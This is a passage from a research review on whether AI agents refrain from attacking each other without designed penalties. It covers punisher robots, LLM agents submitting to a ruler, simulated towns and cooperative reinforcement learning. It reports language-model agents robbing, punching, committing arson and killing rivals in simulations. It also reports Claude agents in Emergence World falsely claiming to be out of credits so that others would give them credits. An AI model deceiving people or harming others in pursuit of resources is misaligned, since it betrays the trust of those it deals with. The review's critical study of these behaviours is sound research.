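A designer can also program the retaliation directly. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) considers a warehouse where one designer's robots return every tool to its place. Another designer adds a robot that saves time by leaving tools lying around. The first designer cannot reprogram the new robot, but can program some of the other robots to punish it.

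In their example, agents meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays −5, and a defector gets 10 from a cooperator, who loses 10. Some of the designer's agents always cooperate. The others cooperate too, but defect against any agent they know to have broken the rule. A rule-breaker gains 8 points when it meets an unconditional cooperator and loses 7 when it meets a punisher. If rule-breakers gain nothing from meeting each other, breaking the rule stops paying once

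punishers/unconditional cooperators > 8/7

Slightly more than half of the designer's agents must therefore be punishers. Harsher punishment lowers that share. If meeting a punisher meant a loss of 80 points instead of 7, a little more than one punisher for every ten unconditional cooperators would be enough.

If outsiders are rational and know about the punishers, they obey, and the punishers never have to act. The punishers then give up nothing to maintain the threat, unlike agents that issue fines in Harvest. But they must be able to observe or receive reports of what others do, and their programming must be fixed so that nobody expects them to back down.

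The number of punishers needed also depends on the rule. Brafman and Tennenholtz change the payoff for mutual cooperation to 0, so that it yields the same total as letting one agent take 10 points from the other. Agents then gain less by breaking a rule that assigns the prize to one of the two roles than by breaking a rule that both should cooperate. The unequal rule therefore needs fewer punishers, but it keeps the peace by requiring one agent to give way.

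Reinforcement learners have to experience punishment before they can learn to avoid it. Announcing it has no effect on them, so the prediction that punishers never act does not apply. Brafman and Tennenholtz treat this as a teaching problem, with a controlled agent as the teacher and a learner as the student. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a teacher that always makes the same move cannot teach the student to cooperate, because defection gives the student a higher reward whichever move that is. The teacher has to make its behavior depend on the student's. If it knows how the student learns, it can plan its moves to change what the student will do later, which is essentially what M-FOS does.

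This arrangement falls between a designed penalty and restraint that agents enforce on their own. The reward function contains no penalty for breaking the rule, but the designer decides what is punished, how severely, and how many agents enforce the rule.

### Agents that submit to a ruler

In *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), nine agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 start with no ruler and no designated punishers. The title comes from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people without a common authority would live in constant conflict and would accept a ruler in exchange for security.

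Each agent begins with 2 units of food and 10 units of land and eats 1 unit of food per day. Once a day, it can farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, the two agents fight and the loser's social status falls. A defeated victim also loses food or land. If the victim concedes, it becomes the robber's permanent subordinate, and so do any subordinates it already has.

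In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent eventually came under a single ruler, which took 21 days in one run. Dai and colleagues compared behavior before and after that point across 85 runs, which also included variations in the agents and their world.

| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery attempts | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
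| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Proposed trades | 13.2% | 22.8% |

Experience had some influence on how the agents came to unite under a ruler. They waited longer to rob again after a victim resisted than after one gave in. When they could remember only one day, they took more than 90 days on average to unite. Dai and colleagues suggest that agents with longer memories recognize sooner that fighting is not working.

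The large drop in robbery is harder to interpret because the instructions forbid subordinates to act against their superior or to resist when the superior robs them. Once everyone has the same ruler, much of the earlier violence is impossible, so the low robbery count may reflect inability to attack as much as restraint. An experiment that kept the ruler but allowed subordinates to rob and resist as before would help separate the two.

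Dai and colleagues also set out much of the process leading to submission in the agents' instructions. They told agents not to concede to a robber they had never lost to, and to concede after losing to the same robber many times. They also said that an agent with a run of losses was unlikely to win, although the odds were close to even. A strength advantage of 0.3, which is more than most pairs have, gives the stronger agent only about a 57 per cent chance of winning. Many agents probably submitted after a run of bad luck.

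The promised protection is uncertain too. The agents are told that a superior will punish outsiders who rob its subordinates, but their list of actions has no separate way to punish. They also didn't need to rob to survive at the start, since farming 10 units of land produces 5 units of food a day on average. They robbed anyway, under instructions that described them as self-centered and eager for status. The experiment shows that language-model agents can move from robbery to obedience, but not that they would invent an authority if the environment didn't already provide for one.

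### Rules that agents write for themselves

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) placed six agents running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in three worlds. In the first, agents gathered resources on a grid and could attack or steal. The second was a public goods game in which each agent had 10 tokens per round and could contribute to a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally, and agents could pay 1 token to take 3 from another agent. The third was a trading game with no punishment action.

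Some groups had no rules. Others started with a blank constitution and voted every ten turns on amendments that members proposed. A third set received rules that an evolutionary search had found in advance, using a language model to write and revise candidates. Each combination ran ten times.

In 30 runs with voting, no group proposed that agents should punish each other at their own expense. The search found such a rule for the public goods game, which required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend 1 token on punishing anyone who had contributed less. Groups with the evolved rules scored 0.472 on a measure that combines productivity, survival and lack of conflict, compared with 0.376 for groups that voted and 0.336 for groups without rules.

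The evolved punishment would have been a serious threat. When all six agents are present, one that contributes nothing while the others give everything gains 7.5 tokens, but it would lose 15 if all five others punished it. No agent in the public goods runs spent a token on punishment. Brafman and Tennenholtz would predict this if the threat worked, but it would also happen if the agents simply obeyed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens. Niranjani and colleagues did not test the rules without the punishment clause, so their results cannot show which explanation is correct.

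They attribute the missing proposals to self-governing agents being reluctant to sanction their own members. That doesn't fit well with their own count, since 29 of the 30 groups adopted penalties, such as a reduced share of resources for low contributors. The groups were willing to have penalties but assumed that someone else would impose them, and nothing in the simulation did. This looks like the second-order free-rider problem, appearing when the groups write their rules. The figure of 30 also slightly overstates the evidence, because agents in the ten trading runs had no way to punish anyone.

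On the grid, groups without rules averaged 2.7 attacks and thefts per run, groups that voted averaged 1.6, and groups with evolved rules had none. Under one evolved rule, agents were not to attack or steal unless somebody had attacked them in the same turn. There was no attack fee, but the search ranked candidate rules by a score that subtracted points for conflict, so the designer penalized aggression in the selection of the rules instead of in the agents' rewards.

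Strict rules can also enforce the wrong behavior. Niranjani and colleagues reduced the multiplier in the public goods game to 0.75, so that every contribution destroyed value, and kept the evolved rules. Agents still contributed, and their groups scored 0.477, compared with 0.513 without rules and 0.536 with voting.

### What the designer still has to supply

Someone who believes that restraint needs a designed penalty could reply that all these environments provide the conditions for one. The agents meet repeatedly, can tell who did what, and can retaliate. If any of these conditions is missing, the threat of retaliation fails.

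For repetition and recognition, the payoff calculation supports this. Suppose that after each round an agent keeps the same partner with probability q, and otherwise meets a stranger who knows nothing of its past and starts by holding fire. Under grim trigger, the condition for peace becomes

γq ≥ 0.5

With γ = 0.99, an agent that changes partners in more than about half of the rounds does better by attacking everyone it meets, unless other agents learn how it has behaved. The lone armed agent in Perolat and colleagues' orchard illustrates the third condition, since its victims could not retaliate.

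An attack penalty applies whatever the other agents do, but the opportunity to retaliate lowers an attacker's reward only when another agent uses it. The same environment can therefore support both peace and constant fighting. In the experiments by Weis and colleagues, agents cooperated or defected under identical payoffs, depending on whom they had trained with and what they knew about their partners. Gathering also had repeated encounters, a single identifiable rival, a beam for each agent and a discount factor of 0.99, but its agents still fought when apples were scarce.

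The claim that designers must penalize attacks is therefore too strong, at least for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A weaker claim, that designers must supply conditions under which agents can deter each other, is well supported but much less informative, because most of those conditions already hold wherever agents meet again and can harm one another. The agents must still learn to deter each other. Weis and colleagues achieved this by choosing a varied set of training partners, a design decision that leaves the payoff for attacking unchanged.

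## Language-model agents in worlds where attacking is cheap

The agents in Gathering learned all their behavior within the game, but language-model agents start with behavior learned in earlier training. A developer trains the model on a large amount of human writing and usually trains it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. In most simulations, the model's weights then stay fixed. Each turn, a program sends the model the rules, the agent's current state and its memories as text, and the model replies with an action.

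A penalty for attacking changes a reinforcement learner's policy even if it appears only as a lower reward. A language-model agent with fixed weights responds to the penalty only if it appears in the text the agent receives, whether as a stated rule, a drop in the agent's energy, or a note from an earlier turn. Telling such an agent that attacking is penalized may also stop it from attacking, even if it has never attacked and would have lost nothing by doing so.

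Memory also limits how much an agent can learn from its own losses. In the simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, an agent's notes last for three steps. An agent that regretted an attack ten steps ago will have forgotten the lesson unless it kept copying the note.

### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami based their world on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, and staying put or sending a message uses 1. Food provides 50 units, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. An agent can also kill a neighbor and take its energy. Attacking uses no energy. It also doesn't use up a turn, because agents enter attacks and movement on separate lines of their reply. The instructions neither direct agents to survive nor forbid killing.

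In the test without food, two agents start side by side with 20 units each, enough for about 20 steps if they stay still. Killing the other agent at the start doubles that and leaves nobody to retaliate. One agent said in its recorded reasoning that its neighbor had already attacked it, which doesn't fit a rule that attacks kill. Either some attacks failed or the agent was mistaken.

The table gives percentages of trials. For the third column, Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence to the instructions telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The last column comes from a separate test in which they told a single agent to fetch treasure from across a poison zone that would soon kill it.

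| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" wording | Shared energy | Followed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 33.3 |

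Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials behind each figure, but it was almost certainly six. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported standard deviations also fit six trials. For instance, with the "game" wording, GPT-4.1-mini shared 2.83 times per trial on average, with a standard deviation of 6.94. Six trials would give those values if the model shared 17 times in one trial and never in the other five.

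GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the ordinary wording and in one of six with the "game" wording. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still occur about 8 per cent of the time. Six trials without an attack are also weak evidence that a model never attacks, because a model that attacked in 39 per cent of such encounters would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing that result. To rule out an attack rate above 5 per cent with the same confidence, a researcher would need 59 trials in a row without an attack. However, the five models that never attacked went through about 60 trials in total across the two wordings, so luck is a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

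Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may come from genuine survival instincts, because they mostly stopped when the prompt described the situation as a game. That is a lot to conclude from a one-sentence change. Killing a rival is an ordinary move in many games, so it isn't obvious that the word "game" should make a model less aggressive, and it had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table of results shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking under the "game" wording, but the accompanying text describes the opposite change. In preliminary tests, replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" led to similar behavior.

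Attacking was free under both wordings, so if the drop in GPT-4o's attacks is real, a sentence reduced them as a designer might have expected a fee to do. Someone who added a fee and rewrote the instructions to explain it could easily mistake an effect of the new text for an effect of the fee.

The poison test gives little support to the idea that a drive to stay alive produced the attacks. If it had, the models that attacked should also be the ones that refused to enter the poison. GPT-4o fits this pattern, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and still walked into the poison every time. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly refused to enter it and never attacked. Model size doesn't explain the results either. Masumori and Ikegami write that aggression appeared only in larger models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller of the two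 Gemini models, did.

The same comparison helps identify restraint. An agent is restrained only if it would gain by attacking, and it's hard to say what an agent gains when nobody has given it a goal. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave up their lives to fetch the treasure in the poison test, so 20 extra units of energy may have meant little to them. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku are better candidates for restraint because they acted as if staying alive mattered, and they were able to do the task, as both fetched the treasure every time when the path was safe. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the clearest case, since it also gave its own energy away. In many of the peaceful trials, the two agents searched for food together until both starved.

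Agents in the larger version of this world had food, and attacking could yield even more there because neighbors carried more. One agent held 343 units, so killing it would yield almost as much as seven helpings of food. Masumori and Ikegami ran populations of up to 60 agents for 1,000 steps, and only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked. GPT-4o agents attacked occasionally and shared a great deal. Among Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, attacks rose when sharing fell.

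Some language-model agents hold back even where attacking carries no penalty. Their restraint may still depend on a designed penalty, applied earlier when the developer trained the model and marked down harmful replies. Masumori and Ikegami trace the agents' survival habits to the human writing in the training data, and restraint could come from there too, since people write about mercy as well as killing. Running the same test on a model before and after its developer's safety training would help separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, the designer of a new world doesn't need to add a penalty for these models, as long as the habit carries over.

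### Laws that nobody enforces

*EMERGENCE WORLD*, by the enterprise AI startup Emergence AI (Fortune, 2026), describes five simulated towns in which violence and theft were illegal but possible. Each town had ten agents and ran for 15 days. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mix of all four. Agents had more than 120 tools for moving around, talking, voting, writing and paying each other. Each agent began with 3 credits, needed credits to recharge its energy, and died if its energy reached zero. Every few days the agents voted on who deserved more credits.

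A crime here means a punch, a theft or an act of arson that succeeded. The last column below divides the number of crimes by ten agents and by the number of days the town lasted, so it understates the rate per living agent in towns where agents died.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Days the town lasted | Crimes per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
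| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 15 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | About 4 | At least 4.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | Under 7 | About 0.03 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 | At least 2.3 |

The Gemini town had nearly four times as much crime in total as the Grok town because it lasted longer. The two towns were about equally violent per day.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the consequences for an agent that committed a crime, and it reproduces the agents' instructions. The rules it describes include no fee for attacking. A thief takes all of the victim's credits, up to 10, and then automatically runs home, and the victim and any bystanders know who did it. An arsonist closes a building for four hours. The designers gave agents a reason to punch by listing it, along with kissing, hugging and writing good blog posts, as a way to restore a score called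 Influence. They did penalize inactivity, so agents that only talked and watched lost energy and Influence faster.

The environment discouraged crime mostly through text. The instructions called violence criminal, and the description of each criminal tool repeated the warning. None of the five articles in the town's founding constitution mentioned violence or theft. A victim could file a complaint at the police station, but that only created a record. Offenders faced consequences only if other agents retaliated or passed a sanction at the town hall with 70 per cent of the vote.

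The seven-vote threshold was hard to reach where crime was common. In the Grok town, five of the ten agents had broken the law by the end of the first day, so the five law-abiding agents would have needed at least two offenders to vote with them. Retaliation didn't deter anyone there either. Within the first 90 minutes, one agent punched another, who punched back, and a third robbed the second and received a threat in return. The fighting continued in chains like this until the town died out, so the agents ended up at something like the warlike equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

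No agent died directly from a crime. Under the rules Akkil and colleagues describe, agents die by running out of energy or being voted out. The Gemini town recorded 683 crimes and lost no agents, while the GPT-5-mini town recorded 2 and lost all of its agents. Thefts may have sped up the end of the Grok town, since a robbed agent cannot pay to recharge, but the totals don't show whether they did.

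The GPT-5-mini town had the second-fewest crimes of the five because its agents were inactive, so it shouldn't count as evidence of restraint. The agents didn't do what they needed to survive, and all died within a week. According to Gizmodo, they made two proposals at the town hall in that time, and nobody voted on either.

The Claude town is better evidence. Its agents stayed alive, cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and never used a criminal tool, though every one was available for 15 days. One agent, the conflict mediator, was even instructed to force confrontations, including physical ones. But these agents had also read that crime was illegal, and there was no town without the warnings for comparison. The Claude models in Masumori and Ikegami's world didn't attack, and they had no such warning. This suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 might have refrained without one too, but those models were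 earlier versions in a much simpler setting.

Counting crimes also misses harm that agents do by talking. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to search the logs for lies, then checked its findings against the record of each agent's credits. The Claude town had the most confirmed cases. In 18 messages, agents with credits to spare said they had none left and were about to shut down, and asked others for one. The number of separate incidents was much smaller, because one appeal sent to five neighbors counts as five messages. Still, these agents were trying to get credits on false pretences without any recorded thefts, so a penalty on the theft tool would not have applied to their lies.

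### What happened in the mixed town

Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues mention restraint within the population as one possible reason. The company's own write-up gives a simpler one, that seven of the ten agents had died. Because so few potential offenders and victims were left, the levelling off is weak evidence of restraint.

Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91 per cent of the crimes in the breakdown by agent. That breakdown adds up to 237 crimes, while Emergence AI's write-up gives a total of 352. The documents don't explain the difference, so the shares are safer to use than the totals. Akkil and colleagues also compared how often each model broke the rules when its agents were mixed with agents running on other models and when all the agents ran on the same model.

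| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Grok's violation rate was about ten times lower in the mixed town than in the Grok town, which Akkil and colleagues attribute to the influence of peaceful neighbors. They may be right, but Grok's roles also changed. It played all ten roles in the Grok town but only three in the mixed town, where Gemini took over the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, both of which had been in the Grok town's first fights. Of the three roles Grok kept, the one that had also been in those fights committed nine of Grok's ten violations in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, and the risk researcher is a good example. It broke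 the rules in 3.6 per cent of its actions when it ran on Grok in the Grok town and in 0.07 per cent when it ran on Claude in the mixed town. But one role isn't enough to show how much of the overall drop came from the change in roles.

The Claude agents' violations got the most attention because Claude agents had committed none in their own town. Emergence AI takes the violations as a sign that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from those around it. The Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all in one episode. Flora had burned down the home of a Claude agent called Kade and had set fire to the public library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. This report classes those acts as sanctions because Kade harmed only the agent that had harmed it. Kade may have picked up the town's habits, or it may have been ready to retaliate from the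 start but never been provoked in the Claude town. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test in a peaceful town with a single arsonist.

All these figures come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each town several times and got different numbers but the same general outcome, and they make no statistical or causal claims about the models. They also chose cheaper models over each company's best. They have released the instructions, settings and logs, so others can repeat the runs as long as the companies keep offering those models.

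Their own remedy is to have the software block a harmful action unless certain conditions hold, instead of asking the agent not to take it. This is more dependable for an operator than a warning or a fee, but a researcher can't tell whether an agent would have held back from an action it was unable to take.

### Selfish agents among others who can kill them

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a band of prehistoric hunter-gatherers. They attached a small penalty to attacking and told some agents in advance to be ruthless. Agents can collect plants, hunt, have children, share food, talk, and rob or fight each other. They die when their health points (HP) run out or when they get too old.

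Each attempt uses 1 HP, whether or not it succeeds. The chance of success is

0.6 + 0.4 × tanh((attacker's strength − target's strength)/5)

with a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.9. The function tanh is zero when the two are equally strong, as all agents are in the standard settings, so an attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A robber that tries to take 6 HP therefore gains 0.6 × 6 − 1 = 2.6 HP on average. The fee would have to be 3.6 HP to cancel the profit. A failed attack triggers no automatic response, which Zhou and colleagues intended, so that agents could express their characters freely.

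A successful attack takes 6 HP from the target and gives the attacker nothing. An agent with the starting 20 HP dies on the fourth successful attack. A lone attacker would need about seven attempts on average and would lose about 7 HP making them. A group that shares the attacks can therefore kill a dangerous neighbor with a fairly small loss to each member, although it still faces the second-order free-rider problem.

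Each run started with eight agents, two of each moral type. Universal agents care about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who share their values, and kin-focused agents only about family. Selfish agents care about nobody, not even their own children. Zhou and colleagues assigned these types through the agents' instructions, and children inherited their parents' type. The selfish agents, whose instructions said they were willing to lie, steal and fight, were the only ones that ever robbed anyone. Individual conduct mostly follows from the instructions, so the study can mainly reveal which types last.

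The table counts the runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps. More than one type could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Agents could normally see each other's moral type as a label. When Zhou and colleagues hid the labels, the selfish agents revealed their type by attacking, and none of their lineages survived. Other agents seem to have penalized aggression in a world whose own penalty for attacking was too small to matter.

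In a run with scarce food, a reciprocal agent proposed in the first step that the group build up its strength and then eliminate the two agents labeled selfish. A kin-focused agent joined in and killed one of them at step 10, and the two allies killed the other at step 15. Neither victim had had any children. The reciprocal agent based its proposal on the labels, before anyone had had time to do much harm. The killings, by agents with a reputation for morality, were therefore a pre-emptive strike driven by the kind of fear that can undo the Hawk-Dove result.

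Selfish agents sometimes killed each other too. They reasoned that another selfish agent would never help them and might attack first.

It is hard to tell how much the selfish agents' aggression harmed them. Children start with 3 HP and usually need food from their parents, but selfish parents were instructed to give them none, so their lines might have died out even without any attacks or punishment. The survival counts don't separate lines that other agents killed off from lines that starved. The samples are also small. Selfish lines survived in two of the eight standard runs, and at that rate they would die out in four runs out of four about 32 per cent of the time, even if hiding the labels had no effect.

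An experimenter could measure how much aggression alone reduces survival by letting selfish agents care for their children and varying only whether the agents are willing to rob. Any difference in survival would then have to come from the robberies and how others responded to them.

### One model in two societies

Zhou and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-5-mini, whose agents had failed to keep themselves alive in Emergence World. In the hunter-gatherer band, its agents hunted in groups, planned when to have children, robbed their neighbors and organized two killings. The model would have seemed passive to someone who had seen only Emergence World, but its behavior in the band alone might have made it seem dangerous.

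The instructions account for much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues told their agents that survival and reproduction were their basic goals, and gave each one a character. Their program also had the model keep notes on every other agent, assess it and plan before acting. When they removed these steps, leaving only a basic loop of reasoning and acting, the agents followed their assigned characters less closely. A second model correctly classified each agent's moral type from its behavior 89 per cent of the time with the full program and 67 per cent with the basic loop. So when language-model agents attack, the instructions may be the reason, as they may have been in *Artificial Leviathan*.

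The evidence for restraint in the Claude models is somewhat stronger, because it comes from two unrelated worlds and three versions of the model, none of which started a fight in either world. But it is still limited to about two dozen short trials and one published run of each town, and all three versions have successors.

These agents learn about penalties for attacking from text, so a researcher could announce a penalty without applying it, or apply one without announcing it, to test whether agents respond to the warning or to the loss. The two-agent world is too short for this test, because an attacker kills the only other agent and has no chance to use what it learned from the penalty. The larger world with food would work if the agents' notes lasted longer than three steps. The test should use GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash because they attack without a penalty, so there are attacks for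 a penalty to reduce.

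## Penalties that stop agents from cooperating

A penalty for using the fining beam can end punishment before it ends aggression. Penalties can also end cooperation among agents that share a single reward and so have nothing to gain by harming each other. This happens when cooperation begins with a risky action that succeeds only if a partner joins in.

*Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) gives the example of two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal. Together they can catch it, but a hunter who tries alone may get badly hurt. Early in training both hunters act at random, so most attempts are lone attempts. If the injuries outweigh the occasional catch, each hunter learns to leave the animal alone.

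In relative overgeneralization, an agent drops an action that is best only when a partner matches it. The agent values each action by its average result across its partners' actions, and while the partners are still exploring, most of those results come from mismatches.

### The penalty game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) gives the standard small example. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff in the table. The penalty k is zero or negative.

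| | Partner plays Left | Partner plays Safe | Partner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | k |
| Safe | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a partner that picks each of the three actions equally often, Left and Right are each worth (10 + k)/3 on average, and Safe is worth 2/3. These values are equal when the penalty k is −8. With a penalty of −5, Left is worth 1.67 and looks better than Safe. With a penalty of −9, Left is worth only 0.33, so both agents turn to Safe and earn 2 instead of a possible 10.

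The penalty affects which equilibrium the learners reach, but it doesn't change the equilibria themselves. Whatever k is, two agents that both play Left, or both play Safe, have no reason to change and never incur the penalty.

Removing the penalty later may not help. Suppose both agents have settled on Safe and now act at random in only one step in ten. The partner then plays Left about 3 per cent of the time, so Left earns 0.33 on average even at k = 0, while Safe earns 1.87. The partner would have to act at random in more than 43 per cent of steps for Left to earn more. As on Zhao and colleagues' grid, the outcome depends on the penalties the agents faced earlier as well as the current one.

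Claus and Boutilier distinguish learners that ignore the other agent from learners that estimate the value of every pair of actions and how often the partner plays each action. The second kind can learn that the reward is 10 when both agents choose Left. But if it weights each reward by how often the partner plays the corresponding action, it still values Left at (10 + k)/3 against a partner that chooses at random.

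In *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of a similar game that differed only in the penalty. One pair of actions earned a reward of 8. If only one agent chose its action from that pair, the reward was 0 in one version and −12 in the other. All other pairs earned 0 in both versions. They trained two common methods, VDN and QMIX, which give each agent a score for each of its own actions and combine the scores into an estimate of the team's reward. VDN adds the scores, while QMIX combines them more flexibly but never lets a higher score for one agent lower the estimate.

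Both methods found the best pair of actions without the penalty but missed it with the penalty. By the end, QMIX estimated the value of the best pair at −7.76, although that pair always gives a reward of 8. The rule for combining scores is partly responsible. It lets each agent choose its action without consulting the others, but it cannot represent an action that is excellent if the partner matches it and terrible otherwise.

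### Predators that stop hunting

In the most common version of this problem, eight predators chase eight prey on a 10 by 10 grid. The predators learn, while the prey follow fixed rules. If at least two predators try to catch the same prey together, the team earns 10 points. If one tries alone, the prey escapes and the team receives a penalty p.

Suppose that a predator next to a prey expects a partner to join with probability q. An attempt is worth 10q + (1 − q)p on average, which is positive only if

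q > −p/(10 − p)

An agent that waits can still be penalized, because the penalty for a partner's lone attempt falls on the whole team. Waiting is therefore worth qp, and an attempt is better once q exceeds −p/(10 − 2p). Both formulas leave out what might happen later in the hunt.

| Penalty p | An attempt has a positive value if q is above | An attempt is better than waiting if q is above |
|---|---|---|
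| −1.25 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| −2 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| −4 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| −5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

For comparison, suppose the partner is also next to the prey and picks at random among six actions: four moves, standing still and catching. The probability that it joins the catch is then one in six, or about 0.17, which is barely enough at a penalty of −2 and too low at −4. In practice a partner is often out of reach, which lowers the probability, though having several predators near the same prey would raise it.

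The experiments roughly fit this pattern. Zhou, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *PAC*, found that QMIX reached the highest reward when there was no penalty, but that only their own method and a weighted version of QMIX learned a usable policy when the penalty was −2. They explain that when uncoordinated attempts outnumber coordinated ones, the penalties dominate the average return and lower each agent's estimate of the value of its own actions.

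Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested penalties as large as −5 in *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The table compares their average returns with the findings of Zhang and colleagues. The highest possible return in Huang and colleagues' version is 40, earned by making four captures with no failed attempts. A dash means the study did not report that method.

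| Method | Zhang and colleagues, p = −2 | Zhang and colleagues, p = −4 | Huang and colleagues, p = −4 | Huang and colleagues, p = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | Stops hunting | Stops hunting | 0 | 0 |
| VDN | Learns | Fails | 0 | 0 |
| QTRAN | Learns slowly | Learns slowly | – | – |
| CW-QMIX (weighted) | Learns slowly | Learns slowly | 16 | 8 |
| OW-QMIX (weighted) | Learns slowly | Learns slowly | 8 | 0 |
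| ResQ | – | – | 40 | 0 |
| QMIX with optimistic exploration | Learns | Learns | – | – |
| POW-QMIX (weighted) | – | – | 40 | 40 |

VDN succeeded with a penalty of −2 and failed at −4. ResQ, which adds a correction term for joint actions, fell from a perfect score to zero between −4 and −5. A designer who raised the penalty in small steps might see no decline in cooperation before it disappeared.

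The intermediate scores probably reflect the same all-or-nothing pattern, with some teams learning to hunt and the rest giving up. Huang and colleagues averaged five runs, so two runs scoring 40 and three scoring 0 would produce an average of 16. One run scoring 40 and four scoring 0 would produce an average of 8.

The studies disagree about three of the methods. Böhmer and colleagues report a return of 0 for VDN at a penalty of −2, but Zhang and colleagues found that it learned. Since −2 is close to the break-even point for a random partner, small differences in setup could plausibly decide the outcome. The studies also differ on CW-QMIX and OW-QMIX at −4. Zhang and colleagues report the median of five runs, which would be 0 if only one or two had succeeded, so the methods must have done better in their experiments than in Huang and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues lengthened the period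 of random exploration and used a different version of the training software, and either might explain the gap. The finding that harsher penalties end cooperation is more reliable than any particular threshold.

A return of 0 here usually means the predators have stopped trying. Zhang and colleagues describe QMIX's final policy as inaction, so a low count of lone attempts would again be misleading.

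Taking away a little reward for wasted time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) subtracted 0.1 points per step in episodes of up to 200 steps, so a team that never hunted could lose 20 points. They still describe predators crowding into a corner as a typical result of relative overgeneralization. They tested two standard learners, and the one whose agents acted on their own observations learned slowly under a penalty and never reached the best performance. The other, whose policy received the observations of all eight predators, earned a positive return only when there was no penalty.

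### What each remedy repairs

The value of an attempt to cooperate depends on how often the partner joins, how the agent averages the results, and whether the agent can tell in advance what the partner will do. Researchers have studied all three factors.

A coordination graph lets agents represent how the value of one agent's action depends on another's. Böhmer and colleagues keep a score for each agent's own actions and add a score for each pair of actions that two connected agents might take. The pair "both catch" can then have a high score while "one catches, the other moves" has a low one. To choose their actions, the agents pass messages along the graph until they find a combination with a high total. A full table for eight agents with six actions each would need about 1.7 million entries, while scores for all 28 pairs of agents need only 1,008. In their hunting experiments, this was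 the only method that solved the harder tasks. However, the agents have to exchange messages or obey a central controller whenever they act.

Li and colleagues let the agents learn which partners matter instead of fixing the graph in advance. As the penalty increased, the agents gave more weight to partners farther away, which makes sense if they have to assemble a group before attacking. With this method, the agents learned to hunt quickly and reliably at every penalty tested. One agent's internal representation also predicted another agent's next action more accurately after the agents had combined information through the graph than before. The learner that received every agent's observations failed, which suggests that raw information isn't enough, though Li and colleagues attribute that failure partly to the size of its input.

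Optimistic exploration makes partners more likely to join during training. Claus and Boutilier had already proposed exploration of this general kind. In Zhang and colleagues' version, each agent has a second network that tracks the best result each action has produced. In its simplest form, the estimate f changes only after a result r that is better than f:

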